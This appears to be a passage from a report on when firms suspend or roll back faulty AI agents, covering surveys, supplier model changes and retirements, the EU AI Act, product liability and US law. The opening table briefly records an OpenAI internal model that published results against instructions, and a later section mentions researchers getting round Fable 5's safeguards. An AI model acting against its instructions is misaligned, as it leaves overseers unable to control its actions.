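| Prompt instruction in Claude Code | Worse code after 16 April 2026 | Complaints, then a 3% drop in a wider evaluation | 4 days | Reverted | Yes |
| OpenAI's long-running internal model | Published results against instructions, 2026 | The model's own conduct in internal use | Not disclosed | Paused, then restored with limits | Yes |

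DPD and Anthropic acted within days, and both could do so easily because DPD's staff were still answering customers and Anthropic only had to remove a line from a prompt. But Starbucks also had an easy alternative and took seven months, so ease of withdrawal is at best part of the explanation.

Public cases make bad publicity look like a more common trigger than it is, because people outside a company rarely hear about rollbacks that happen for other reasons. Suppose firms carry out 1,000 rollbacks in a year, 20 of them after bad publicity. If all 20 make the news, along with 1% of the other 980, or about ten, then two-thirds of the publicly known rollbacks would have followed bad publicity, although the true share is 2%.

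Publicity also gets credit for decisions that had other causes. The reports about MyCity led to warnings within days, but the chatbot was taken down only when a new mayor wanted savings. Reporters described the errors at Starbucks in February, but the company had also been hearing from its employees. Outsiders can see that the decision came after the article, but they can't see what managers discussed in between.

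### Sinch's survey of 2,527 executives

Surveys can capture rollbacks that never made the news. Sinch (2026) announced that 74% of surveyed enterprises had rolled back or shut down an AI agent for customer communications after a governance failure. The figure was 81% among enterprises that called their guardrails fully mature.

Sinch surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in January and February 2026, with help from an outside research institute. They worked in ten countries, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. An independent panel supplied the respondents, and Sinch says they were not identified by which vendor they used. The sample is large, but the results depend on what each executive knew and counted as a rollback.

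It isn't entirely clear which organisations the 74% covers. The press release applies it to enterprises in general, but Sinch's online summary applies it only to organisations that had put an agent into production, which were 62% of the sample. If the summary is right, about 46% of all the organisations surveyed had rolled one back. The figure also counts organisations rather than agents. TechRadar's *The most advanced organizations aren’t failing less; they’re seeing failures sooner* refers to "at least one" agent, so a bank that switched off one of 20 agents for an afternoon could count the same as a shop that ended its only one.

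Exposure of personal data was the most common cause of rollbacks, at 31%, followed by hallucinations (false statements to customers) at 22% and a lack of auditability at 16%. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* lists these as the leading factors. The percentages refer to everyone who answered, since Sinch's chart also includes the 4% who had a different cause, the 24% who reported no rollback and the 2% who didn't know. Among those with a rollback, data exposure accounted for about 42%, hallucinations for 30% and poor auditability for 22%.

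Publicity isn't on the list, but the list doesn't show how firms learned of the faults. A firm might learn from its own logs or from a newspaper that its agent had leaked an address.

Sinch attributes the higher rollback rate among firms with mature guardrails to better monitoring, which lets them notice faults that others miss. That would fit the evidence on silent failures, but other explanations fit the figures equally well. For example, firms with mature guardrails may run more agents. If each agent independently has a 30% chance of being rolled back, a firm with four agents has a 76% chance of at least one rollback, and a firm with five has an 83% chance. One extra agent would then produce the whole seven-point gap without any difference in monitoring.

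Firms could also have built better guardrails because they had to roll back an agent. Or the gap could reflect regional differences. Sinch reports a rate of 63% in North America and 83% in its Asia-Pacific edition, which could create the gap if more of the Asia-Pacific firms called their guardrails mature. To choose between these explanations, Sinch would need to compare firms in the same region with the same number of agents, and ask whether the guardrails or the rollback came first.

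Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, interprets the same figure in two ways. He argues that governance can't be the fix, because if it were, mature teams would roll back less. He also says that higher rollback rates reflect better monitoring and control. But if a rollback shows good control, a high rate isn't evidence that governance has failed.

Sinch has an interest in the first interpretation because it sells communications infrastructure, which it presents as the missing part. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between respondents' satisfaction with their infrastructure and their confidence in their AI deployment. But Sinch also writes that confidence isn't associated with fewer failures, so the correlation is weak evidence about what would prevent a rollback. The survey also found that 91% of organisations with a rollback had considered or were considering a new communications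 provider, but this doesn't show that changing provider helps.

The survey is reasonable evidence that rollbacks of customer-service agents are common in large firms. It can't show whether the rollbacks came too late, because Sinch has published no figures on how long the faults lasted before anyone acted. The rollbacks did not deter firms from investing in AI, as 98% of those surveyed planned to increase their investment in AI communications in 2026.

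### Gartner's forecast

The research firm Gartner predicts that 40% of companies will "demote or decommission" autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance failures, according to IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem*. Demoting an agent presumably means giving it less autonomy, which this report would call a restriction. Gartner expects many of these failures to come from applying the same controls to every agent, which gives some too much freedom and others too little.

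This is a forecast, and it is hard to compare with the 74% in Sinch's survey. Gartner refers to autonomous agents in general, while Sinch refers to agents that communicate with customers, which many companies adopted early. A company that rolled back an agent for a day would also count in Sinch's survey, even if it didn't permanently reduce the agent's powers.

SAN cites a widely quoted figure from a survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, in which about 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives in 2025, up from 17% a year earlier. S&P emphasizes projects that never got from a trial into production. Cancelling a trial may be a sound decision, but it doesn't show how long a firm would keep a faulty agent that was already serving customers.

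## What happens when the model supplier changes or retires the model?

A firm usually rents the language model inside its agent from a supplier, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The supplier can alter the model, cut off a customer or stop serving the model to anyone. The retailer's refund agent can therefore get worse even when the retailer has released no changes, and the version the retailer wants to restore may no longer exist.

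### Changes the owner didn't make

A firm's software specifies a model by name. The name can be a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which refers to one particular model, or an alias, which points to whichever model the supplier chooses. OpenAI's *Changelog* gives an example from July 2026, when the alias gpt-5.6 pointed to GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI points an alias at another model, every agent that uses the alias becomes a new version that day.

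Suppliers also update models without renaming them. OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026 and of GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Both updates applied to ChatGPT and to the API that firms' agents use. The May update reduced long answers and bullet points. That could break an agent whose answers go to a program that expects a list, even though most readers would welcome the change.

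Suppliers sometimes change a model by accident, or reverse a change soon after making it. In January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned at ChatGPT's "Extended" setting, and it took 25 days to restore the old level. In June 2025, the company rolled back an o4-mini snapshot less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. Anyone using that model went through two changes in a week, both made by OpenAI.

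The software around the model can change too. The faults that Anthropic fixed in April 2026 also affected its agent toolkit, so firms that had built agents with it were exposed. OpenAI gave about six months' notice that it would shut down its Agent Builder, stored prompts and evaluation service on 30 November 2026. A firm that relied on all three would have to rebuild its agent and, at the same time, the tests needed to check it.

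A canary can't detect a supplier's change if the old and new versions both use the affected model.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A firm that fed those answers straight into another program would have had an outage, even if the code itself was no worse.

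### What a dated snapshot protects

Shortly before that study appeared, Willison (2023), in *5th June 2023*, quoted OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick on models in the API: "The models are static there." A firm that pins its agent to a dated snapshot relies on this kind of promise. Microsoft makes a similar promise for generally available models on its Azure cloud. It keeps their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) fixed and says that security patches don't affect the output.

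Pinning an agent to a model snapshot protects it when the supplier points an alias at a different model. The agent can still be affected by new safety filters or by faults in the servers that run the model, as in Anthropic's problems of September 2025. The supplier can also still retire the snapshot.

It can also be hard to tell whether a snapshot has stayed the same. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Regression in Realtime API Model Behavior*, a customer claims that a dated voice model became less consistent from early January 2026. The claim is unverified, but a customer could support it by rerunning the same requests and comparing the new answers with those saved in December.

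On Azure, a firm also has to choose what happens when its pinned model retires. One setting upgrades the agent as soon as Microsoft names a new default version, another upgrades it only at retirement, and a third never upgrades it, so the agent stops working on the retirement date. When two versions of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. That model had not been available for standard deployments before, so customers who wanted to test it first had to use another deployment type.

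For the retailer, an untested upgrade would probably be better than an agent that stops. Pausing the agent costs $15,000 a day, while each percentage point of extra wrong decisions costs $1,000. The upgrade is cheaper unless wrong decisions rise by more than 15 points, from 4% to above 19%, or the new model makes a more expensive kind of mistake. The retailer should still move to a tested replacement earlier and keep the automatic upgrade only as a backup.

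### How much notice suppliers give

The written policies differ considerably. The table draws on the pages of OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Microsoft.

| Supplier | Minimum notice | Preview models | On the retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | Sometimes as little as 2 weeks | Requests fail, though some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |
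| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | No separate figure | Requests fail |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days, but the date is normally set at launch, 18 months ahead | 30 days | Standard deployments move to the replacement unless the customer has opted out; reserved capacity does not |

Azure customers know a model's retirement date long in advance, but Microsoft names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before that date and grants no extensions. Both OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to act faster, OpenAI for safety or compliance and Microsoft for security or compliance.

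Retirement dates also depend on where a firm buys the model. Anthropic says that Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement schedules for Claude models. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4.1 on Azure on 14 October, three months before OpenAI's shutdown date. A firm should therefore follow the schedule of the company that serves its requests, which may not be the company that trained the model.

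Actual notice can be shorter than the stated minimum. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on 14 January 2027. Its policy promises six months for generally available models, and the announcement in its list gives no reason. OpenAI's community forum has a complaint thread about the shutdown coming "without required notice". Anthropic has kept to its minimum but has rarely gone beyond it lately. Its five dated announcements from December 2025 to September 2026 gave 60 to 62 days' notice. Claude Opus 3 had about six months in 2025.

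A supplier can remove a model from a consumer product long before removing it from the API. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February but left the API unchanged, so agents that called the model through the API had another 11 months. Likewise, employees could lose GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while their firm's own agent kept calling it through the API. In mid-November 2026, the only version of GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's list of API shutdowns was its cybersecurity preview. A firm that runs its work inside ChatGPT has less control. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, business workspaces move to the newest models automatically and can keep some older ones only for a limited transition.

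Sixty days is enough to test a replacement on refund decisions. It is too short for the six-month holdout that would measure cancellations.

### When the version to restore has gone

The retailer can revert to an earlier version only while the supplier still serves its model. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead. Suppose the refund agent runs on Sonnet 4.5 and the retailer moves all its traffic to Sonnet 5.5 on 1 November. If chargebacks take 45 days to arrive, the first would appear on 16 December, over two weeks after the old version stopped working. If the retailer moved on 10 October instead, the first would appear on 24 November, leaving six days to revert.

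Automatic rollback is dangerous if the version it restores has been retired. Suppose wrong decisions rise from 4% to 6% in December, crossing the hard threshold that triggers rollback. If the software still lists Sonnet 4.5 as the known-good version, it will send 10,000 conversations a day to a model that returns only errors, turning a modest fault into a complete outage.

The retailer should therefore store an expiry date with every version it might restore, and the rollback software should check that date before it acts. Both OpenAI and Microsoft let software look up retirement dates, although OpenAI's date field is optional. The team should get a warning early enough to test another version before the last sound one expires.

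The retailer has never run the old prompt on the new model, so restoring that prompt is not a true revert, and the combination needs its own canary.

### A prompt tuned for one model

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* offers some controlled evidence that a prompt's effect depends on the model. It tested five variants of a prompt on two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with 30 cases per task. The effects differed between the models. Adding general rules to the user's message cut Qwen's passes from 26 to 9 on a task that required answers with citations from supplied documents. The experiment didn't move a working agent from one model to another, so it can't show how much performance is lost in a typical migration.

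Customers' own reports describe real migrations but are less reliable. WebPlanning-AI sells planning software that people control by voice. In *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*, a forum post from 2026, it gives the success rates of three OpenAI voice models at turning spoken commands into tool calls:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| gpt-realtime, the pinned snapshot | 98–100% |
| gpt-realtime-1.5 | About 75% |
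| gpt-realtime-2 | 0–20% |

The slowest responses also went from about 6 seconds with the old model to 14 with gpt-realtime-2. The old model had an advantage because the company had built its product around it since November 2025. The company was also asking OpenAI not to retire that model. OpenAI now recommends a later replacement, gpt-realtime-2.1, which might do better.

Another firm runs telephone agents in Romanian. In *Realtime regression in non-English production voice agents* (2026), it reports that an agent using the listed replacement for its model snapshot wrongly told a patient that a clinic had a neurology department. The old snapshot had not made such mistakes in similar calls. The firm rejected a larger model because it cost about three times as much. It offered transcripts to OpenAI but published no error rates.

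These two cases show that a supplier's "recommended replacement" may behave differently from the model it replaces. We can't tell from them how often migrations go wrong, because firms whose migrations went well have little reason to post about them.

A move to another model can also fail for technical reasons. Anthropic says that Claude models from version 4.7 onwards return an error if a request changes the temperature, a setting that controls how much answers vary. Kore.ai's *Action Required*, a notice to users of its agent platform, tells those moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 to rename the setting that limits the length of answers. These faults are easy to find in a test, but an engineer who changes only the model's name during an emergency rollback may get nothing but errors. Each stored version should therefore include its settings.

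### Losing a model without notice

Anthropic had to disable Claude Fable 5 three days after it went on sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Access returned on 1 July, after about 18 days.

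Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, according to Fortune (2026). A firm that had moved an existing agent to Fable 5 that week could therefore return to its previous model, but a firm with a new agent that only worked on Fable 5 had no earlier model to go back to. Buying the model through a second cloud would not have helped, because the suspension applied everywhere. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft also had to wait longer than Anthropic's direct customers for the model to become available again.

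The restored model also has a new filter. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a coding agent set to use Fable 5 could get some answers from a weaker model, although users are told when this happens. A firm should treat the restored model as a new version and start with a canary release.

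Firms may also have legal work to do. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may need controls wherever an internal tool or agent automatically sends requests to an export-controlled model. That could include indirect use by foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce.

A supplier can also cut off one customer while it keeps selling the model to others, as OpenAI planned to do in 2026 with Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Such a cutoff wouldn't appear on a retirement schedule. Cursor's customers would lose OpenAI's models inside the tool, even if they could buy them directly.

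### Preparing for a supplier's change

The most useful protection is a second model, preferably from another supplier, with its own tested prompt. If the retailer had no second model during an 18-day suspension, sending the agent's work to employees would cost $270,000. With a second model that was wrong 5% of the time, compared with 4% for the usual model, the extra errors would cost $18,000, a saving of $252,000. Keeping the second model ready at $25,000 a year in engineers' time and test runs would pay for itself if the chance of such a suspension were above about 10% a year. It would also help with ordinary retirements, which are far more common.

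To detect unannounced changes, the retailer can run a fixed set of test conversations and compare the agent's decisions with stored ones. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends a set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run on every change. Because the retailer may not know when the supplier changes the model, it has to run the tests on a schedule, such as every day. The order records and the date have to stay frozen, because otherwise a coat that qualifies for a refund today will be past the refund deadline next month. If the prompt, records and tool results are fixed, a lasting change in the decisions suggests that the supplier changed the model.

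Some decisions will vary by chance, but with an unchanged agent they are as likely to improve as to get worse. The retailer could therefore alert someone when at least six decisions have changed and all of them for the worse. The probability of that on any one day is at most

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64

or about one false alarm every two months. With 200 conversations, 192 of which the agent originally decided correctly, a rise in wrong decisions from 4% to 8% would add about eight errors. If the change corrected none of the old errors, the first run would catch it about four times in five. The person who gets the alert only has to read a handful of conversations, so this limit can be fairly sensitive.

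The retailer should ask for a contract that gives it enough notice to complete its slowest important check, a dated snapshot of the model, and advance warning of changes to filters and tools. If it buys a finished agent, the contract should also require the seller to pass on the model supplier's notices at once, because the retailer may have to choose a replacement model itself. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, the automation platform Make told customers that workflows using two retired Claude models would fail unless the customers chose another model.

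Neither a contract nor a promise of notice would have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June. A firm that can't accept this risk could run an open-weight model on its own servers. It would have to maintain the servers and accept any difference in quality, but it could keep using the old version for as long as it had a copy and the hardware to run it, even if the supplier retired it.

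## When does the law require a firm to suspend or withdraw an agent?

Few laws require a firm to switch off a faulty agent, though the firm may owe money to people the agent harms, such as customers wrongly refused by the retailer's refund agent. The main exception is the EU's AI Act. From December 2027, it will require firms to suspend an agent as soon as they have reason to suspect a risk, but only if the agent is a "high-risk" system.

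### Which agents are high-risk in the EU

A system is high-risk under the AI Act if it is part of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the annex's fields. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, also mentions credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

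An agent that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan is therefore normally high-risk. The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks in these fields, such as sorting applications by date, unless the system profiles people. Retail refunds aren't on the list, so the retailer's agent isn't high-risk, and neither are most customer-service agents. But a new tool can change an agent's category. If the retailer also let its refund agent approve applications for store credit, the agent would become high-risk, even if credit came up in only 1% of its conversations.

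The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish the technical standards.

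The delay doesn't affect the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A refund agent must already meet that requirement. The General Data Protection Regulation also applies. If the agent shows a customer someone else's address, the retailer generally has 72 hours after learning of the leak to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This is probably the most common legal deadline for a customer-service agent, since exposure of personal data was the leading cause of rollbacks in Sinch's survey.

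### The deployer's duty to suspend

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires a deployer, a firm that uses an AI system in its own business, to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

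"Reason to consider" is a much lower standard than proof. A graded sample in which one ethnic group fares far worse than others would almost certainly meet it. It is less clear whether a single alarm would meet it if only 27% of such alarms are real. No court has yet had to decide this, because the duty isn't in force.

Article 26 has no exception for a suspension that would do more harm than it prevents. The retailer could reasonably keep a faulty refund agent running during repairs if the alternative was a two-day queue, but a deployer of a high-risk agent can't rely on that argument alone. The definition of risk may help the deployer. The Act borrows it from EU product law, under which a product presents a risk only if the potential harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. A firm could argue that a small rise in errors stays within that limit.

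The article also doesn't specify whether reverting to an earlier version counts as suspending use. A firm that can show the earlier version is free of the fault has a good argument that the system no longer presents the risk, but reverting isn't enough if both versions share the fault.

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a firm can't leave the job to someone who isn't allowed to pause the agent. Deployers must also keep any automatic system logs under their control for at least six months. Most chargebacks arrive within that time, but some lawsuits come later, so six months is a poor default for a firm that expects disputes.

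### The provider's duty to correct or recall

The provider, which supplies the system, has more options. If it has reason to consider that its high-risk system doesn't comply with the AI Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately bring the system into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and to tell the deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

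The Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than this report does elsewhere, to mean stopping further supply of a system. Firms that already have the system could go on using it. A recall gets the system back from those firms or takes it out of service.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

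Until the provider has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. An engineer should therefore save a complete copy of the faulty version and its logs before reverting an agent.

The amending law delays the chapter that contains Articles 20 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, but in practice they are probably delayed too, because they apply only to high-risk systems and the delay includes the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

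A firm that builds its own high-risk agent on a rented model and uses it under its own name is normally both the provider and the deployer. It must monitor, suspend, correct and report, and it can't pass these duties to the model's supplier. Breaching either the provider's or the deployer's duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms.

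### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes firms pay for harm from defective products but doesn't order them to withdraw anything. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that manufacturers are liable regardless of fault. A firm that develops software for its own use can also count as a manufacturer.

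Traditionally, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. The new Directive removes this defence for defects caused by software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates, if these are within the manufacturer's control. A firm that can change or revert its agent at any time has that control. If a prompt edit in March makes the agent dangerous, the firm can't escape liability by showing that the agent was safe when it was released in January.

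The Directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of private data. An agent that deleted a customer's family photos could cause such damage. The Directive doesn't cover discrimination alone or purely financial losses, such as when a refund agent refuses a $40 refund. It therefore gives the retailer little reason to roll back its refund agent.

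A firm might hesitate to roll back its agent because a court may consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective. However, a recall alone doesn't create a presumption of a defect, and leaving a dangerous version live would lead to more injuries and so more claims.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. A substantially modified product counts as new on the day of the change, so a major update can bring an older agent under the rules.

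Customers can generally rely on the Directive against a private firm only once their country has passed its own law, which each member state had to do by 9 December 2026. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first adoption 11 months before the deadline. By June, only about a third of member states had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The German government adopted a draft in December 2025 that was meant to follow the Directive closely, according to *PLD implementation tracker*. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

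### The Rite Aid order

No US federal law gives deployers a general duty to suspend a faulty AI system. However, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices, and this can end in a ban, as it did in the FTC's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas. Employees followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. In one five-day period, the system matched a single stored image more than 900 times in over 130 stores. A hard threshold on matches per person would have caught this, since nobody can visit that many stores in five days.

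According to the FTC, Rite Aid hadn't properly tested the system's accuracy before using it and didn't monitor the rate of false matches afterwards. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security or surveillance. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. Before using similar biometric systems, it must assess the risks and set up a monitoring programme. It must stop using any such system if it can't control the risks to consumers.

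The order binds only Rite Aid, and it concerns biometric surveillance, which is far more intrusive than a refund agent. Its reasoning could still apply to other systems. The FTC's complaint was partly about the lack of monitoring, so a firm can't assume that not measuring its errors will protect it.

### Guidance for American banks

The Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) in April to replace the 2011 version. It covers how banks manage the risks of statistical models, such as those that predict whether a borrower will repay, but excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the guidance, banks should use their own risk management to decide how to control such systems. The regulators plan to ask for information about these systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management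 Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

The guidance creates no duty to suspend a model, even one it covers. If a model stops performing as expected, it may need adjustment or redevelopment, depending on the bank's policy. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. A bank that knowingly let a badly faulty agent keep handling payments could still face such action.

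The guidance recommends "effective challenge", a practice that is also useful outside banking. Experts who are independent of a model's developers examine the model critically and have enough standing to get it changed. At the retailer, such an expert could review any decision to keep a faulty version live.

### Colorado and the other states

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States, but replaced it before it took effect. The first version would have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess their systems every year and report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the replacement, which the governor signed in May 2026, contains none of those duties.

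Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, doesn't require firms to suspend or withdraw a system. It applies from 1 January 2027 to automated systems that materially influence decisions about education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. Retail refunds aren't on this list either.

A deployer covered by the law must tell people that it uses such a system. If someone gets an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the system's role. On request, the person can correct wrong data and, if commercially reasonable, have a human review the decision. Deployers must also keep records, which may include version numbers and change logs, for three years.

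Colorado came closest to requiring a pause in draft rules from October 2026. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*, these would have made a deployer pause an adverse outcome, where possible, while it corrected the affected person's data. The pause would have applied only to that person's outcome, and the system would have kept making decisions about everyone else.

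Colorado's law also requires developers of covered systems to notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time, including changes to a model's parameters or default settings. This could help firms whose suppliers change models without telling them. But the requirement applies only if the developer marketed, configured or contracted the system for the decisions the law covers, so it probably won't cover most general-purpose models.

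Colorado adopted its final rules in November 2026, but the attorney general can't enforce the law yet because the AI company xAI has challenged it in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the court to block the law, and enforcement can't begin until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Firms still have to comply from 1 January unless the court decides otherwise.

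California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The state's separate law on access to human customer service regulates escalation and doesn't require a rollback.

New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 target a small number of companies that build the most advanced models, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*. The Illinois law, for example, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. A retailer that rents one of these models doesn't take on the developer's duties, and it shouldn't rely on the state to forward a report that affects its agent.

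### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A firm can be liable for what its agent tells a customer even if no law requires it to withdraw the agent. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

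In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't responsible for its chatbot's statements. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to double-check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

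The tribunal didn't order Air Canada to correct or withdraw the chatbot, or consider how many errors would make it unreasonable to keep the chatbot live. Its decisions also don't bind other courts. The case is good evidence that blaming the chatbot for a false statement is a weak defence, but it doesn't set a standard for when a firm must roll back an agent.

The retailer would rarely pause its agent because of claims like this. Suppose a bad version makes 200 extra wrong decisions a day and one in 1,000 of the affected customers wins $800. The expected cost of claims is $160 a day, compared with $15,000 for a pause.

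### A refund agent that treats one group worse

On Tuesday 18 January 2028, an employee at the retailer grades a sample of conversations and finds that the agent wrongly refuses refunds in 20% of conversations with customers who write in Arabic, compared with 4% for everyone else. These customers have 300 conversations a day, so the agent makes 48 extra wrong refusals a day.

The retailer sells in the EU and Colorado. It uses a second agent, bought from a vendor, to decide applications for store credit. The table shows what would follow if the employee found the same problem in either agent, assuming the laws described above are in force by then.

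| Rules | Refund agent | Store-credit agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No duty to suspend | The retailer suspends use and informs the vendor and the authority without undue delay. The vendor corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls the system immediately, and reports any serious incident by 2 February |
| EU discrimination law | The retailer ends any unlawful treatment; no fixed deadline | Same |
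| EU product liability | Nothing, because the loss is financial | Same |
| FTC | The retailer must not continue an unfair practice; no fixed deadline | Same |
| Colorado's AI law | Nothing | The retailer explains each rejection within 30 days, so by 17 February for one made that Tuesday, and offers correction and human review on request |
| Colorado's discrimination law | The retailer ends any unlawful treatment; no fixed deadline | Same, but a court can divide the fault between the retailer and the vendor |
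| US bank guidance | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply to a retailer, and excludes agentic AI even at a bank |

Discrimination law matters most for the refund agent. EU law bans discrimination by ethnic origin in the sale of goods and services. The ban includes indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough reason. Writing in Arabic isn't an ethnic origin, but most of the affected customers may share one. The law doesn't specify a form of rollback, so the retailer can choose any that ends the unequal treatment.

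Reverting these customers to the old version would cost almost nothing if that version treats them fairly. If it doesn't, the retailer can send their conversations to employees. The agent normally escalates 40% of conversations, so employees would take on another 180 a day. That is 15 hours of work, or $450, slightly less than the $480 that the extra errors cost at $10 each. The retailer should make sure employees who read Arabic are available, because making one group wait longer would also be worse treatment.

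### What a record of ignored alerts does

Suppose the retailer's software had flagged the Arabic conversations on 28 December, three weeks earlier, and an engineer had closed the alert without reading any of them. The agent would have made about 1,000 extra wrong refusals by 18 January. The retailer could no longer credibly claim that it learned of the problem on that date.

For the store-credit agent, an alert like this could mean that the duty to suspend began in December, because the duty under Article 26 starts when a firm has reason to consider that there is a risk. Authorities can also consider negligence or intent when they set a fine. In a discrimination case under EU law, once customers present facts that suggest discrimination, which could include the alert, the firm has to prove that there was none.

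In Colorado, the attorney general normally gives a firm 60 days to correct a violation of the state's AI law if it can be corrected, but doesn't have to if the violation was knowing or repeated. Ignoring an alert about wrong decisions doesn't itself break that law, which doesn't require accurate decisions. Ignoring an alert that the software had stopped sending the required explanations would be much more damaging to the firm. The attorney general's department has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", according to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw objects that the statement doesn't define those terms or bind future decisions.

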